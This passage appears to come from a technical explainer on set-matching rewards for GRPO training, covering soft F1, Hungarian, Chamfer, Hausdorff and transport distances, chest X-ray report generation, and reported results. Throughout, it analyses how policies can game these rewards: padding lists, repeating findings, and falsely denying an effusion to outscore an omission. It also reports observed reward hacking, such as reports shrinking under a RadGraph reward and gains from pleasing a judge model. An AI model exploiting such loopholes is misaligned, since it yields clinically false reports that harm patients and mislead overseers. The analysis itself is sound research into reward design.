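| Average of the two lengths (soft F1) | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| The longer length | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| The shorter length (number of pairs) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Recall ranks the long output first, and precision ranks the short output first. Dividing by the number of pairs ranks both the long and short outputs above the medium one. Only soft F1 and dividing by the longer length rank the medium output first.

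Soft F1 and dividing by the longer length treat guesses differently. Under soft F1, an extra item raises the expected score if its expected contribution to the total is more than half the current score, as with extra words in word F1. Under division by the longer length, an extra item can't lower the score until the output is as long as the reference. After that, its expected contribution must exceed the full current score to raise the expected score. A policy that can estimate the reference's length would therefore do best to fill its list to that length and then stop.

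Rewards with several terms can mix these incentives. STAR-OPD divides its basic matching term by the length of the reference, but it divides its most heavily weighted term, which counts the pairs with both target and aspect correct, by the number of pairs. Another term is the share of output items whose target occurs in the review. An empty output contains no invented targets and could otherwise score well on this term, so Sun and colleagues set it to 0 for empty outputs.

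An output with a single item can still score about as well under STAR-OPD's reward as one with several correct items. Suppose a review has six reference items. One output gives a single correct item, and another gives six, of which three are fully correct and three have only the aspect wrong. If only fully correct items count, their F1 scores are 0.29 and 0.50. With the default weights, STAR-OPD's reward is 0.63 for the single item and 0.62 for the six. These rewards leave out a term for the probability the teacher assigns to the chosen aspects, which would probably favour the single item further.

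The model showed no sign of learning to write short lists, and its F1 rose. The reward only scales how strongly the model imitates its teacher on each output, by a factor between 0.2 and 3. With GRPO, the same reward would control list length more directly.

Fixing the number of items avoids the problem altogether. Zhao, Cao and Ling (2026), in *Where Research Ideation Begins*, trained a model with eight billion parameters to read a scientific paper and name exactly three of its limitations. The reference contains limitations that later papers cited and tried to address. A judge model gives each pair of limitations 0, 0.2, 0.6 or 1.0, depending on whether they share nothing, the general type of problem, the affected part of the method, or the specific shortcoming. The reward is

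1.0 × match + 0.3 × coverage − 0.2 × redundancy + 0.1 × format

The match score pairs each output item with at most one reference item, and vice versa, so that total similarity is as high as possible, then divides that total by the number of reference items. Dividing by the reference length alone doesn't encourage padding, because the output length is fixed at three items. Coverage is the number of reference items that the output can match with a similarity of at least 0.6, divided by the most that three items could match. Redundancy is the average similarity between the output's own items. Format is 1 if the output contains exactly three readable items.

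Because of the coverage term, improving a weak match can earn more reward than improving a moderate one by the same amount. With three reference items, raising one match from 0.2 to 0.6 adds 0.23 to the reward, because it increases both match and coverage. Raising it from 0.6 to 1.0 adds only 0.13. GRPO's results fit this incentive. Graded recall, which gives the same partial credit as the match term, rose from 0.410 to 0.452, while the share of reference limitations that the model recovered in their specific form rose only from 0.226 to 0.241.

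These figures come from an evaluator that was not used in training. A second evaluator, built on the same model as the judge in the reward, measured a gain of 0.057, compared with 0.042 from the independent one. Some of the apparent improvement therefore probably came from learning to score well with that judge. Human raters also found a small improvement, rating 80% of outputs both faithful to the paper and useful for further work, up from 76%.

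### What happens to repeated items?

One-to-one matching gives no credit for repeating an item if the other reference items are unrelated to it. When the reference has two unrelated items, a list that names one of them scores 0.67, and a list that names it twice scores 0.50. But if the two reference items have a similarity of 0.6, the repeated item gets 0.6 credit for matching the other one, and the score rises to 0.80. This could easily happen with "small left effusion" and "small right effusion". Removing exact duplicates before scoring stops helping once the policy learns to reword them.

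The redundancy term of Zhao and colleagues also catches reworded copies, but it penalises any two similar items, even if both are correct. In their tests, the match term alone gave a graded recall of 0.458. Adding coverage, redundancy and format in turn raised it to 0.472, 0.481 and 0.485. The later gains are small, and they report these results only for the evaluator that uses the same model as the reward's judge.

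One-to-one matching penalises an output that divides the same facts into items differently from the reference. If the reference has separate items for a normal heart and clear lungs, an output that covers both in one item can score at most 0.67. The same limit applies to an output that splits one reference item into two. The method works best when the task fixes what an item is, as it does for boxes and triples.

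### How similar is similar enough?

Unrelated items rarely have a similarity of exactly 0, particularly if a program compares characters. With a reference of four items, an output with one correct item has a soft F1 of 0.40. If unrelated items have an average similarity of 0.3, adding three of them brings the total similarity to 1.9 and raises the soft F1 to 0.48, so padding improves the score. If the program sets every similarity below 0.5 to 0, the same padding lowers the soft F1 to 0.25.

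Yuan and colleagues count a predicted interaction as a match only if the verbs and the objects each have an embedding similarity above 0.8 and the boxes for person and object each overlap by more than 0.5. Every match scores 1. This removes credit for vague resemblance, but it also means that GRPO no longer gets a higher reward for a near miss than for a wild guess. Ignoring similarities below the threshold and giving graded credit above it can keep some of the benefits of both approaches.

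When items have several fields, they can be paired using only the more reliable ones. STAR-OPD pairs items by target, aspect and sentiment, but not by the wording of the opinion. Two correct extractions may begin or end the quotation at slightly different words, and Sun and colleagues expected this to make the pairing unstable. In the final test, they check the opinion after pairing and accept it if its character-level F1 is at least 0.5. No term of the reward covers the opinion, so the model learns to quote it only by imitating its teacher.

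Partial credit is most dangerous when a small change in wording reverses the meaning. Candidate C scored 0.75 when its false sentence, "There is no left pleural effusion", received no credit. If a similarity measure scores that sentence above 0.43 against "There is a small left pleural effusion", C scores higher than B, and the reward is again higher for denying the effusion than for leaving it out.

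## How can free text be scored as an unordered set of sentences?

Gulluk and colleagues treat each sentence of a report as an item and use an encoder to measure how similar two sentences are. The method doesn't require extracting or labelling the findings first, so it works on any text that a program can split into sentences. It has the same problem as word overlap with candidate C, the report that denies the effusion.

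### From a report to a reward

A chest X-ray report has a Findings section, which describes what the radiologist sees, and an Impression section, which states the conclusions. The policy writes both, each inside its own pair of tags. A program then computes the reward:

1. Check that every tag occurs exactly once, in the right order and with text inside. If so, the output earns a format reward of 1. If not, its whole reward is 0.
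2. Split each section into sentences.
3. Compute an embedding for every sentence with all-mpnet-base-v2, a general-purpose encoder.
4. Compute the distance (1 − cos)/2 between every output sentence and every reference sentence in the same section. With n output sentences and m reference sentences, this gives a matrix M with n rows and m columns.
5. Reduce the matrix to a single number D, the distance between the two sets. Reordering the sentences only reorders the rows, which leaves D unchanged.
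6. Add the parts:

R = format + (1 − D_Findings) + (1 − D_Impression)

The maximum is 3. If every output in a GRPO group has the right format, the format term is the same for all of them and does not affect the advantages.

The two sections count equally regardless of length. An Impression is often a single sentence, which can then influence the reward as much as all the Findings together. Embedding each sentence on its own also loses context from the other sentences. In "There is a left effusion. It has grown since the last scan", the second sentence is embedded without the information that "It" refers to the effusion.

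### What each distance forgives

Step 5 can use any of several formulas, which differ in which mistakes they fail to penalise. M_ij is the distance between output sentence i and reference sentence j.

The Chamfer distance finds each sentence's nearest neighbour in the other report and averages the distances in both directions:

D = ½ [ (1/n) Σ_i min_j M_ij + (1/m) Σ_j min_i M_ij ]

The first average rises when the output contains sentences with no support in the reference, and the second rises when the output misses sentences in the reference. Several sentences can share the same nearest neighbour, so Chamfer distance doesn't penalise repetition. Because it averages over sentences, one bad error in a long report has little effect on the score.

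The Hausdorff distance keeps only the worst case:

D = max { max_i min_j M_ij , max_j min_i M_ij }

The score depends only on the worst sentence. A report that misses three findings may score the same as one that misses only one, and adding one of the three missing findings does not raise its score.

Optimal transport treats the output as a pile of goods to ship to the reference. Each output sentence holds 1/n of the goods and each reference sentence must receive 1/m. A plan γ says how much to ship from i to j, and D is the cost of the cheapest plan:

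D = min_γ Σ_ij γ_ij M_ij / max(M), where row i of γ sums to 1/n and column j to 1/m

This version doesn't penalise a report for saying everything twice, because the shares stay the same, but it does penalise one that repeats a single finding at the expense of the others. Dividing by the largest entry of M rescales the costs to between 0 and 1, with side effects described below.

Partial transport ships only a fraction ρ of the goods:

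D = min_γ Σ_ij γ_ij M_ij / max(M), where rows sum to at most 1/n, columns to at most 1/m, and all of γ to ρ

It leaves out the poorest matches between sentences without penalty. Gulluk and colleagues define it with ρ set to 0.5, 0.8, or the shorter length divided by the longer. The last choice removes any penalty for omissions as long as everything in the output is correct.

Unbalanced transport lets a plan ship too much or too little, for a price:

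D = min_γ Σ_ij γ_ij M_ij / max(M) − εH(γ) + τ KL(row sums ‖ 1/n) + τ KL(column sums ‖ 1/m)

The KL terms grow as the shipped amounts depart from the equal shares, and a smaller τ reduces the penalty for departing. H is the entropy of the plan, which spreads the shipments out and makes the problem faster to solve. This distance penalises a missing or invented sentence less than balanced transport does. If one sentence on each side has no counterpart and the rest match exactly, the penalty is 63% of the balanced penalty at τ = 0.5 and 79% at τ = 1, ignoring the entropy term.

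The last two distances start from the Hungarian one-to-one pairing and differ in how they charge for leftover sentences in the longer report. The nearest-neighbour variant (Hungarian-NN) charges each leftover its distance to the closest sentence on the other side:

D = [ Σ_matched M_ij + Σ_leftover nearest distance ] / max(n, m)

The count-penalty variant (Hungarian-Pen) charges a flat fee α for each:

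D = Σ_matched M_ij / min(n, m) + α |n − m|

Hungarian-NN penalises a leftover sentence less if it resembles something in the other report. Hungarian-Pen applies the same penalty to every leftover sentence, whether it invents a fracture or makes a harmless remark. With α = 0.5, the higher of the two values in the paper, D is at least 1.5 when one report has three more sentences than the other, so the term 1 − D is negative.

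Gulluk and colleagues also define a version of transport with only the entropy term (Sinkhorn), and Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares the distances between sentences in one report with those in the other. Gromov–Wasserstein seems a poor fit here because two reports can have the same distances between their sentences while describing entirely different findings.

### The four reports, scored

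This example uses invented distances. Identical sentences are 0 apart, sentences about different findings are 0.4 apart (a cosine of 0.2), and "There is a small left pleural effusion" is only 0.05 from "There is no left pleural effusion" (a cosine of 0.90).

B omits the effusion. Its three sentences all have exact matches in the reference, so the first Chamfer average is 0. Three of the four reference sentences have exact matches in B, and the effusion is 0.4 from its nearest neighbour, so the second average is 0.4/4 = 0.1. D is half the sum of the two averages, 0.05, and the reward is 0.95. In C, the effusion and its denial are each other's nearest neighbours, at a distance of 0.05. Both averages are 0.05/4 = 0.0125, so D is also 0.0125 and the reward is 0.9875.

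| Distance | A: reordered | B: omits the effusion | C: denies the effusion | D: one finding, four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chamfer | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.9875 | 0.85 |
| Hausdorff | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Optimal transport | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| Partial transport, ρ = shorter/longer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| Unbalanced transport, τ = 0.5, no entropy term | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
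| Hungarian-NN | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Hungarian-Pen, α = 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Hungarian-Pen, α = 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.70 |

Every distance gives A full marks. All except partial transport rank the false report C above the incomplete report B. Partial transport avoids this by giving B full marks too, but it would also give full marks to a report consisting only of "The heart size is normal."

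If these four made up a GRPO group, the Chamfer rewards would become advantages of about +0.90, +0.05, +0.69 and −1.65. Training would reinforce the false denial roughly thirteen times as strongly as the omission, compared with between three and four times under word F1. The Hausdorff rewards would give +1.13, −1.00, +0.86 and −1.00, so training would make the false denial more probable and the omission, which is true but incomplete, less probable.

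C is B with one false sentence added, which raises the Chamfer reward by 0.0375. The true sentence would have raised it by 0.05, so the false one gets three quarters of the credit just for mentioning the effusion.

In this example the Hausdorff reward favours a contradiction, although Gulluk and colleagues suggest that it penalises a model for contradictory observations. A contradiction usually lies close to the sentence it contradicts, and the reward penalises sentences that are far from everything in the other report. C can never score below B, however far apart the encoder places the effusion and its denial, because the effusion missing from B is already 0.4 from everything in B.

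Chamfer could rank them correctly with a better encoder. C would rank below B if the encoder placed the effusion and its denial more than 0.2 apart (a cosine below 0.6). That threshold is half the distance between different findings.

### How close are a finding and its denial?

The argument depends on the invented figure of 0.05, but several studies have measured comparable pairs. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) tested all-mpnet-base-v2, the encoder in the X-ray reward. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared several popular encoders. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited software that uses cosine similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction keeps its meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example from SONAR, another sentence encoder.

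| Pair of sentences | Encoder | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" (Truong and colleagues) | all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.81 | 0.095 |
| "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and its negation (Cao) | Nine encoders | 0.93 to 0.97 | 0.015 to 0.035 |
| "Withhold the study drug…" and "Administer the study drug…" (Frias) | nomic-embed-text-v1.5 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
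| A sentence of over 40 words about grants and a negated near-copy (*Text Corpora as Concept Fields*) | SONAR | 0.98 | 0.01 |

These are single examples, probably chosen because they are striking, but a larger test by Cao supports the same conclusion. He took sentences from a standard similarity dataset, negated them with a rule-based tool, and used eight recent encoders to measure the cosine between each sentence and its negation. All the cosines were between 0.6 and 1, which correspond to distances between 0 and 0.2. With different findings 0.4 apart, none of these pairs would be far enough apart for Chamfer to rank C below B.

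The assumed distance of 0.4 between different findings may be too large, since sentences from X-ray reports share a subject and a style. Most of Cao's encoders gave dissimilar sentences cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, so 0.4 is at the far end of the range. If different findings were 0.2 apart, a denial would have to be more than 0.1 from the finding it denies for C to fall below B. All four pairs in the table are still too close, though the first is only slightly so. In 99.27% of cases, the encoders placed a sentence closer to its negation than to a dissimilar sentence.

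None of these sentences comes from an X-ray report, where findings are often short. In a short sentence, "no" is a larger share of the words and might move the embedding further than in a longer one. A value of 0.05 looks like a reasonable guess for a general encoder, and B and C would keep the same ranking even if that guess were quite far off.

The encoder behind the X-ray reward does worse than most on negation. In Cao's test, it picked the true paraphrase of a sentence over its negation 71% of the time, against an average of 77% for the eight newer encoders. On a harder set that mixes negation with antonyms, it scored 31%, below the 33% expected from guessing among the three options. Truong and colleagues report that it scored 8.1% on NevIR, a search benchmark in which two queries differ by a negation and each has its own matching document. The encoder must get both queries right, so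 guessing gives 25%. An encoder that ignores the negation does worse than guessing because it ranks the documents the same way for both queries and always gets one of them wrong.

### The encoder registers the "not"

*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) studied encoders that embed both images and text. Adding "not" shifted the embedding by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. The embedding therefore contains information about negation, but cosine similarity changes little. For vectors of length 1, the distance (1 − cos)/2 is a quarter of the squared length of the shift, so a shift of 0.31 gives a distance of 0.024.

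Frias argues that the usual tests exaggerate the problem. People negate a sentence by changing a word or two, but they paraphrase it by changing most of the words. In tests built from natural examples, reversals therefore share more words with the original than paraphrases do, so an encoder that responds to wording will seem to get the meaning backwards. When Frias matched reversals and paraphrases for word overlap, the best two of nine encoder configurations scored the paraphrase above the reversal 79% to 90% of the time. The samples were small, with ten pairs of each kind per task.

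That result shows that embeddings can represent negation to some extent, but it helps this reward less, for two reasons. First, the natural pattern is the one a policy produces. After supervised fine-tuning, it writes in the phrasing of the reference reports, so a false denial will share most of its words with the reference. Second, Chamfer needs a wide margin between a finding and its denial, while a tiny margin can be enough to rank them correctly. In Frias's tests, the average cosine gap between faithful and reversed versions ranged from 0.0009 to 0.087, which is at most 0.044 on the distance scale.

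### Left and right, large and small

A report can also get the side or size of a finding wrong, and encoders seem to do no better on these errors. In *QureRadEmbed*, Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues (2026) tested a general four-billion-parameter encoder on triplets of radiology descriptions, in which one of two options agrees with the first description on a single detail. The encoder chose correctly 66.1% of the time for left versus right and 52.1% for size, where chance is 50%.

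Encoders also represent numerical details poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025), thirteen encoders averaged 54% on a retrieval test that depended on such details, where guessing would score 50%. They did best on decimals such as 0.5 (62%) and no better than chance on four-digit numbers. In the software that Frias audited, changed quantities were harder to detect than negations. The check missed all 56 rewrites that broke the meaning of an instruction, because it flagged only cosine similarities below 0.6 and the lowest among the 56 was 0.832.

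Putting both abnormalities on the wrong side of the chest left word F1 at 1.00. A score based on the distance between the two sets of sentences would probably drop by a few hundredths.

### Does a better encoder solve it?

Truong and colleagues retrained all-mpnet-base-v2 on 248,000 triples, each containing a sentence, a hedged version ("will probably go") and a negated version. Training moved the hedged version's embedding closer to the original's and the negated version's further away. The cosine between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39, which corresponds to a distance of 0.305. At that distance, Chamfer would rank C below B. The model's NevIR score rose from 8.1% to 40.6%.

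Retraining lowered the encoder's average over 56 ordinary tasks from 58.8 to 57.1 and its retrieval score from 43.1 to 35.8. Treating hedged and unhedged sentences as nearly equivalent is also questionable in radiology, where "possible effusion" and "effusion" can lead to different decisions.

A fix that takes less compute is to give more weight to the embedding dimensions that respond to negation, without retraining the encoder. Cao learned these weights from examples, but they raised the accuracy of all-mpnet-base-v2 on simple negation only from 71% to 74%.

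Prabhu and colleagues trained their encoder on radiology reports, using examples that changed one attribute at a time. It chose correctly on 99.6% of artificial triplets across ten attributes, including side and size. Accuracy was much lower on real reports. The researchers swapped left and right in one sentence of a report and checked whether the altered report scored lower than an accurate paraphrase of the whole report. With one embedding per report, the altered version scored lower for 10% of X-ray reports and 7% of CT reports. Matching sentence by sentence, with a rule that measures support and coverage much as Chamfer does, raised these figures to 45% and 63%. GREEN, a language model that reads both reports and explains the errors, reached 81% and 78%.

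Splitting a report into sentences helps with local errors, because one wrong word is no longer outweighed by a page of correct text, but it does not consistently improve agreement with radiologists. Prabhu and colleagues compared rankings of reports with the errors that doctors had counted in them. Sentence matching raised the rank correlation from 0.122 to 0.178 on one dataset but lowered it from 0.336 to 0.301 on another. GREEN reached 0.211 and 0.445, but it took 2,755 seconds per thousand pairs, compared with 8.8 for whole-report embeddings. At that speed, scoring one training batch of 64 reports would take about three minutes.

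Models that read two sentences together and output one score fall between these extremes. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) found that such models handled all types of negation well, with one exception, while nearly all models that embed each text separately did poorly. Reading sentences together takes one pass per pair, or 16 passes for two reports of four sentences each. These models can also be unreliable. Frias tried one that predicts whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. It scored 0.83 at telling faithful rewrites from broken ones on one set of examples, but 0.53, close to chance, on a set from a separate writing session.

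### One sentence, many matches

The formulas would still have some problems with a perfect encoder. Chamfer allows one sentence to be the nearest neighbour of many. Suppose a reference reports a small effusion on the left and another on the right, and the encoder places these two sentences 0.03 apart. If the output mentions only the left effusion, the Chamfer reward is still 0.99, because that one sentence is close to both reference sentences. Hungarian-Pen with α = 0.1 gives 0.90.

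Repetition can also reduce the penalty for a false sentence. A report with all four correct findings and an invented fracture, at a distance of 0.4 from every sentence in the reference, has a Chamfer reward of 0.96. If the policy adds five more copies of "The heart size is normal", the fracture becomes one sentence in ten instead of one in five, and the reward rises to 0.98.

Reuse helps, though, when one report combines findings that another lists separately. Radiologists often write "There is no pleural effusion or pneumothorax" instead of two sentences. If the combined sentence is at a distance of 0.1 from each of the two, Chamfer gives it 0.90, while Hungarian-Pen with α = 0.5 gives it 0.40 because the report is one sentence short. Chamfer seems the better choice when writers divide their findings differently, and one-to-one matching when similar findings must stay separate, but X-ray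 reports have both features.

### What rescaling does to short reports

Optimal transport gives that combined sentence a reward of 0. Both distances are 0.1, so dividing them by the largest distance turns both into 1, the maximum. The same happens whenever all the entries of M are equal and above zero.

They are always equal when both sections consist of one sentence, because M then has a single entry. Dividing that entry by itself gives 1, unless the sentences are identical, in which case the division is 0/0 and needs a special rule. The transport reward for such sections is therefore just exact match. If the reference is "No active cardiopulmonary disease", then "No active disease" scores 0, and so does "Large right pneumothorax". One-sentence sections are common. Of the five sample reports that Gulluk and colleagues include in one of their prompts, three have a one-sentence Impression.

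With longer reports, dividing by the largest distance can reward irrelevant sentences. Candidate D, which states the same finding four times, has a transport reward of 0.25. If the policy adds an irrelevant sentence at a distance of 0.5 from every reference sentence, the largest distance grows from 0.4 to 0.5. Every other distance is then divided by a larger number and shrinks, so the reward rises to 0.36. Without the division, the reward would fall from 0.70 to 0.68.

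Dividing by a fixed constant would avoid both effects, and (1 − cos)/2 already lies between 0 and 1. Chamfer, Hausdorff and the two Hungarian distances use it without rescaling. Gulluk and colleagues report GRPO results only for Chamfer and Hausdorff, so the rescaling problem did not affect their trained models. They used the transport distances to choose among finished reports.

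## What happened when these rewards trained models to write chest X-ray reports?

Chest X-ray reports are the best-documented test of these rewards. Four research groups used GRPO or a variant of it to train models to write them. One group used distances between sets of sentences as the reward, and the others used clinical metrics or counts of shared word sequences. All four measured success mainly with automatic metrics, which often give conflicting results.

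### What the metrics measure

| Metric | What it compares |
|---|---|
| BERTScore | The words of the two reports, using embeddings that depend on context |
| RadGraph F1 | The clinical entities that a program extracts from each report, such as "effusion" or "left", and the relations between them |
| CheXbert F1 | The labels that a classifier gives each report for 14 categories, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart |
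| GREEN | The matching findings and significant errors that a language model identifies when it reads both reports |
| RadCliQ | A weighted combination of BERTScore, RadGraph F1, a CheXbert similarity and BLEU (shared word sequences), built to agree with radiologists; lower is better |

CheXbert F1 can be reported as a micro or macro average. Micro F1 is calculated from all the labels pooled together, so common findings affect it most. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each category, so rare findings count as much as common ones.

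CheXbert F1 is a better measure than word overlap when a report denies a finding that is in the reference. The four-finding reference report has two positive labels, one for the effusion and one for the opacity. Candidate B omits the effusion and candidate C denies it, so each has only the positive label for the opacity. Both get an F1 of 0.67 if every label that isn't positive counts as absent. But the labels don't record which side a finding is on, so a report that puts the effusion on the wrong side of the chest still gets full marks.

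BERTScore closely resembles the Chamfer distance reward. It pairs each word with its nearest neighbour in the other text, in both directions, much as Chamfer distance does with sentences. A higher BERTScore after Chamfer training is therefore weaker evidence of better reports than a gain on a metric that works differently.

### Set distances as rewards

Gulluk and colleagues trained three models that read images and text and have two to four billion parameters: Qwen3-VL-2B, Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemma3-4B. They used two collections of X-rays with reports, MIMIC-CXR (about 180,000 training examples) and ReXGradient (about 239,000). They trained each model with SFT and then with GRPO in groups of eight, using one of four rewards: correct format alone, or correct format plus exact match, Chamfer distance or Hausdorff distance.

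These are the scores for the Findings section, averaged over the three models:

| Reward | ReXGradient: BERTScore | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 | MIMIC-CXR: BERTScore | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 0.329 | 0.234 | 0.688 | 0.316 | 0.202 | 0.495 |
| Format only | 0.332 | 0.239 | 0.692 | 0.316 | 0.203 | 0.500 |
| Exact match | 0.333 | 0.247 | about 0.66 | 0.287 | 0.172 | 0.473 |
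| Chamfer | 0.353 | 0.254 | 0.718 | 0.333 | 0.218 | 0.498 |
| Hausdorff | 0.335 | 0.247 | 0.699 | 0.336 | 0.219 | 0.515 |

The format reward acts as a control. It barely changed the scores, probably because nearly every output already had the right format after SFT and the advantages were close to zero. The larger gains from the set distances must therefore come from what those rewards measure, not from additional training.

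The paper's main result is an average relative improvement of 6.8% in BERTScore, 7.8% in RadGraph F1 and 4.5% in CheXbert F1. The BERTScore figure matches the average of Chamfer's gain on ReXGradient and Hausdorff's gain on MIMIC-CXR, the larger gain on each dataset. Choosing one distance in advance for both datasets would have given smaller gains on most metrics. Relative to SFT, Chamfer improved the three metrics by an average of 6.3%, 8.2% and 2.5% across the two datasets, and Hausdorff by 4.1%, 7.0% and 2.8%.

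Results also varied widely between the models in these averages. On ReXGradient, Chamfer training raised Qwen3-VL-4B's RadGraph F1 from 0.237 to 0.282 but lowered Qwen3-VL-2B's from 0.247 to 0.224. On MIMIC-CXR, it left the smaller model slightly below its SFT starting point on both RadGraph F1 and CheXbert F1.

Each score is an average over five random seeds, and the scores vary little between seeds. For Qwen3-VL-4B after Chamfer training on ReXGradient, the standard deviation rounds to 0.000 on all four main metrics. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce such similar scores, so the seeds probably affect only how a single trained model samples its test reports. If so, the small deviations don't measure how much the results would change if someone repeated the training.

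METEOR, a word-overlap metric that gives extra weight to recall, was higher with Chamfer distance on ReXGradient but higher with Hausdorff distance on MIMIC-CXR. For the Findings of Qwen3-VL-4B on ReXGradient, it rose from 0.322 to 0.381 with Chamfer and fell to 0.300 with Hausdorff. On MIMIC-CXR, it fell from 0.315 to 0.274 with Chamfer and rose to 0.362 with Hausdorff. The datasets may favour different distances, but chance differences between training runs could produce the same pattern.

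### The Impression section

The results for the Impression section are harder to call an improvement. These are the scores on MIMIC-CXR, with RadGraph F1 first and CheXbert F1 second:

| Reward | Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 0.219 / 0.616 | 0.199 / 0.608 | 0.195 / 0.593 |
| Format only | 0.217 / 0.624 | 0.208 / 0.628 | 0.199 / 0.599 |
| Exact match | 0.264 / 0.562 | 0.276 / 0.558 | 0.246 / 0.578 |
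| Chamfer | 0.250 / 0.573 | 0.254 / 0.620 | 0.234 / 0.606 |
| Hausdorff | 0.147 / 0.640 | 0.142 / 0.659 | 0.225 / 0.623 |

The best reward depended on the metric. Exact match gave all three models their best RadGraph F1 and their worst CheXbert F1. Hausdorff gave all three their best CheXbert F1, but it lowered the RadGraph F1 of both Qwen models by about 30%.

Exact match did well here even though it almost never rewards a long report, perhaps because it applied only to the Impression. Gulluk and colleagues put the Impression inside the answer tags, and an "exact-match accuracy reward", as they call it, normally checks the text there. Many normal studies end with a stock sentence that a model can match word for word, such as "No active cardiopulmonary disease". An Impression that describes several abnormalities is much harder to match.

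That would also explain the other results. A policy that learns to write stock conclusions for normal studies matches their entities perfectly, which raises RadGraph F1, but it misses abnormalities, which lowers CheXbert F1. The exact-match reward produced the lowest average CheXbert F1 of the five conditions for both sections on both datasets. It also made the Findings on MIMIC-CXR worse, as might happen if the reward did not depend on them.

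Hausdorff's result is more puzzling. For Qwen3-VL-4B, BLEU-1, the share of single words that match, fell from 0.163 to 0.094 when computed over all the Impressions together, but only from 0.313 to 0.309 when averaged over individual Impressions. The first score penalises a model whose total output is too short, so the model may have learned to write brief Impressions that name the right conditions, which is enough to score well on CheXbert, but leave out the details that RadGraph counts. The paper reports no radiologist's assessment of any output, so it doesn't show whether a radiologist would find these Impressions better or worse than before.

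### Choosing among finished reports

The same distances can also be used to choose among generated reports without further training. No reference report is available when making this choice, so Gulluk and colleagues measured how far each candidate was from 5,000 reports in the training data and kept the closest candidate. They tested this on 1,000 images, with five candidates per image and 13 combinations of model and prompt. The models included commercial ones from OpenAI, Google and Mistral.

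Their main table overstates the benefit because, for each model and metric, it gives the best result from any of 24 selection rules, chosen after the test scores were known. Much of the gain still remains with a single fixed rule. Using Chamfer distance to the nearest few training reports raised BERTScore by an average of 12.8% and a version of RadGraph F1 by 10.5%, compared with choosing a candidate at random.

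With this rule, the RadGraph score rose by 13.3% for studies with no abnormality, 9.5% for those with one and only 1.6% for those with several. This makes sense because the rule picks the most typical-sounding candidate without using the X-ray, and a typical report is more likely to be right for a healthy patient than for one with several problems.

Selection can also start before the reports are finished. The model writes the first sentence of every candidate report, and then after each further sentence the program drops the half of the remaining candidates that are furthest from the training reports, until one remains. This would save between 42% and 61% of the tokens. With Chamfer distance, the average BERTScore was 0.275 whether the program dropped candidates early or chose among complete reports.

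How much selection helped Qwen3-VL-4B depended on its training reward. This table compares a random candidate with the best result from any selection rule, for Findings on ReXGradient:

| Training reward | BERTScore: random | BERTScore: selected | RadGraph F1: random | RadGraph F1: selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.331 | 0.360 | 0.237 | 0.272 |
| Exact match | 0.331 | 0.355 | 0.242 | 0.266 |
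| Chamfer | 0.351 | 0.351 | 0.282 | 0.282 |
| Hausdorff | 0.333 | 0.353 | 0.242 | 0.263 |

Even the best of 24 rules hardly helped the model trained with Chamfer, probably because its candidate reports had become nearly identical. That would also explain why its scores barely vary between seeds. This is an inference, since the paper does not measure how much the candidates differ. The model trained on exact match still produced very different candidates. For example, some of its reports on one normal X-ray described umbilical catheters, which doctors use in newborns.

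The format-only model with selection scored higher on BERTScore than the Chamfer-trained model and came fairly close on RadGraph F1. Chamfer training may therefore have partly taught the model to always write the typical report that selection would have picked from a more varied set. If so, Chamfer training would probably help least with patients who have several findings. The paper breaks down results by number of findings only for selection, so they don't show whether this is true.

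### Clinical metrics as rewards

If the aim is clinical accuracy, a clinical metric seems the obvious reward. Gundersen and colleagues tested this on RadVLM, their X-ray model with eight billion parameters. They applied GRPO with four different rewards, one at a time, for report writing. One of them, GLEU, comes from machine translation and measures shared word sequences. All the scores below are percentages except the length, which is the average number of characters:

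| Reward | BERTScore | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert micro F1 | CheXbert macro F1 | GREEN | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 53.3 | 19.0 | 49.0 | 30.5 | 29.1 | 207 |
| RadGraph F1 | 48.8 | 20.1 | 34.1 | 18.4 | 23.5 | 93 |
| RadCliQ | 59.2 | 25.8 | 57.0 | 33.4 | 32.7 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 61.6 | 23.9 | 56.5 | 35.1 | 33.1 | 206 |
| GLEU | 59.2 | 25.3 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 33.7 | 209 |

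Training on RadGraph F1 improved only RadGraph F1, and by just 1.1 points, less than training on any of the other three rewards did. One reason may be that the evaluation used a version of the metric that gives partial credit, while the reward used a stricter one. The reports also shrank to less than half their original length, which Gundersen and colleagues describe as a strong sign of reward hacking.

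Training on RadCliQ, the composite reward, improved every metric, but so did training on BERTScore or GLEU. RadCliQ training gave the best results on four of the seven metrics in the full comparison, including RadCliQ itself and its component RadGraph F1. On the two metrics least similar to RadCliQ, it scored 29.9 on ROUGE-L (the longest word sequence the reports share, allowing gaps), compared with 29.8 for GLEU training, and 32.7 on GREEN, compared with 33.7. The GREEN comparison may slightly favour GLEU, because longer reports tend to score higher on GREEN.

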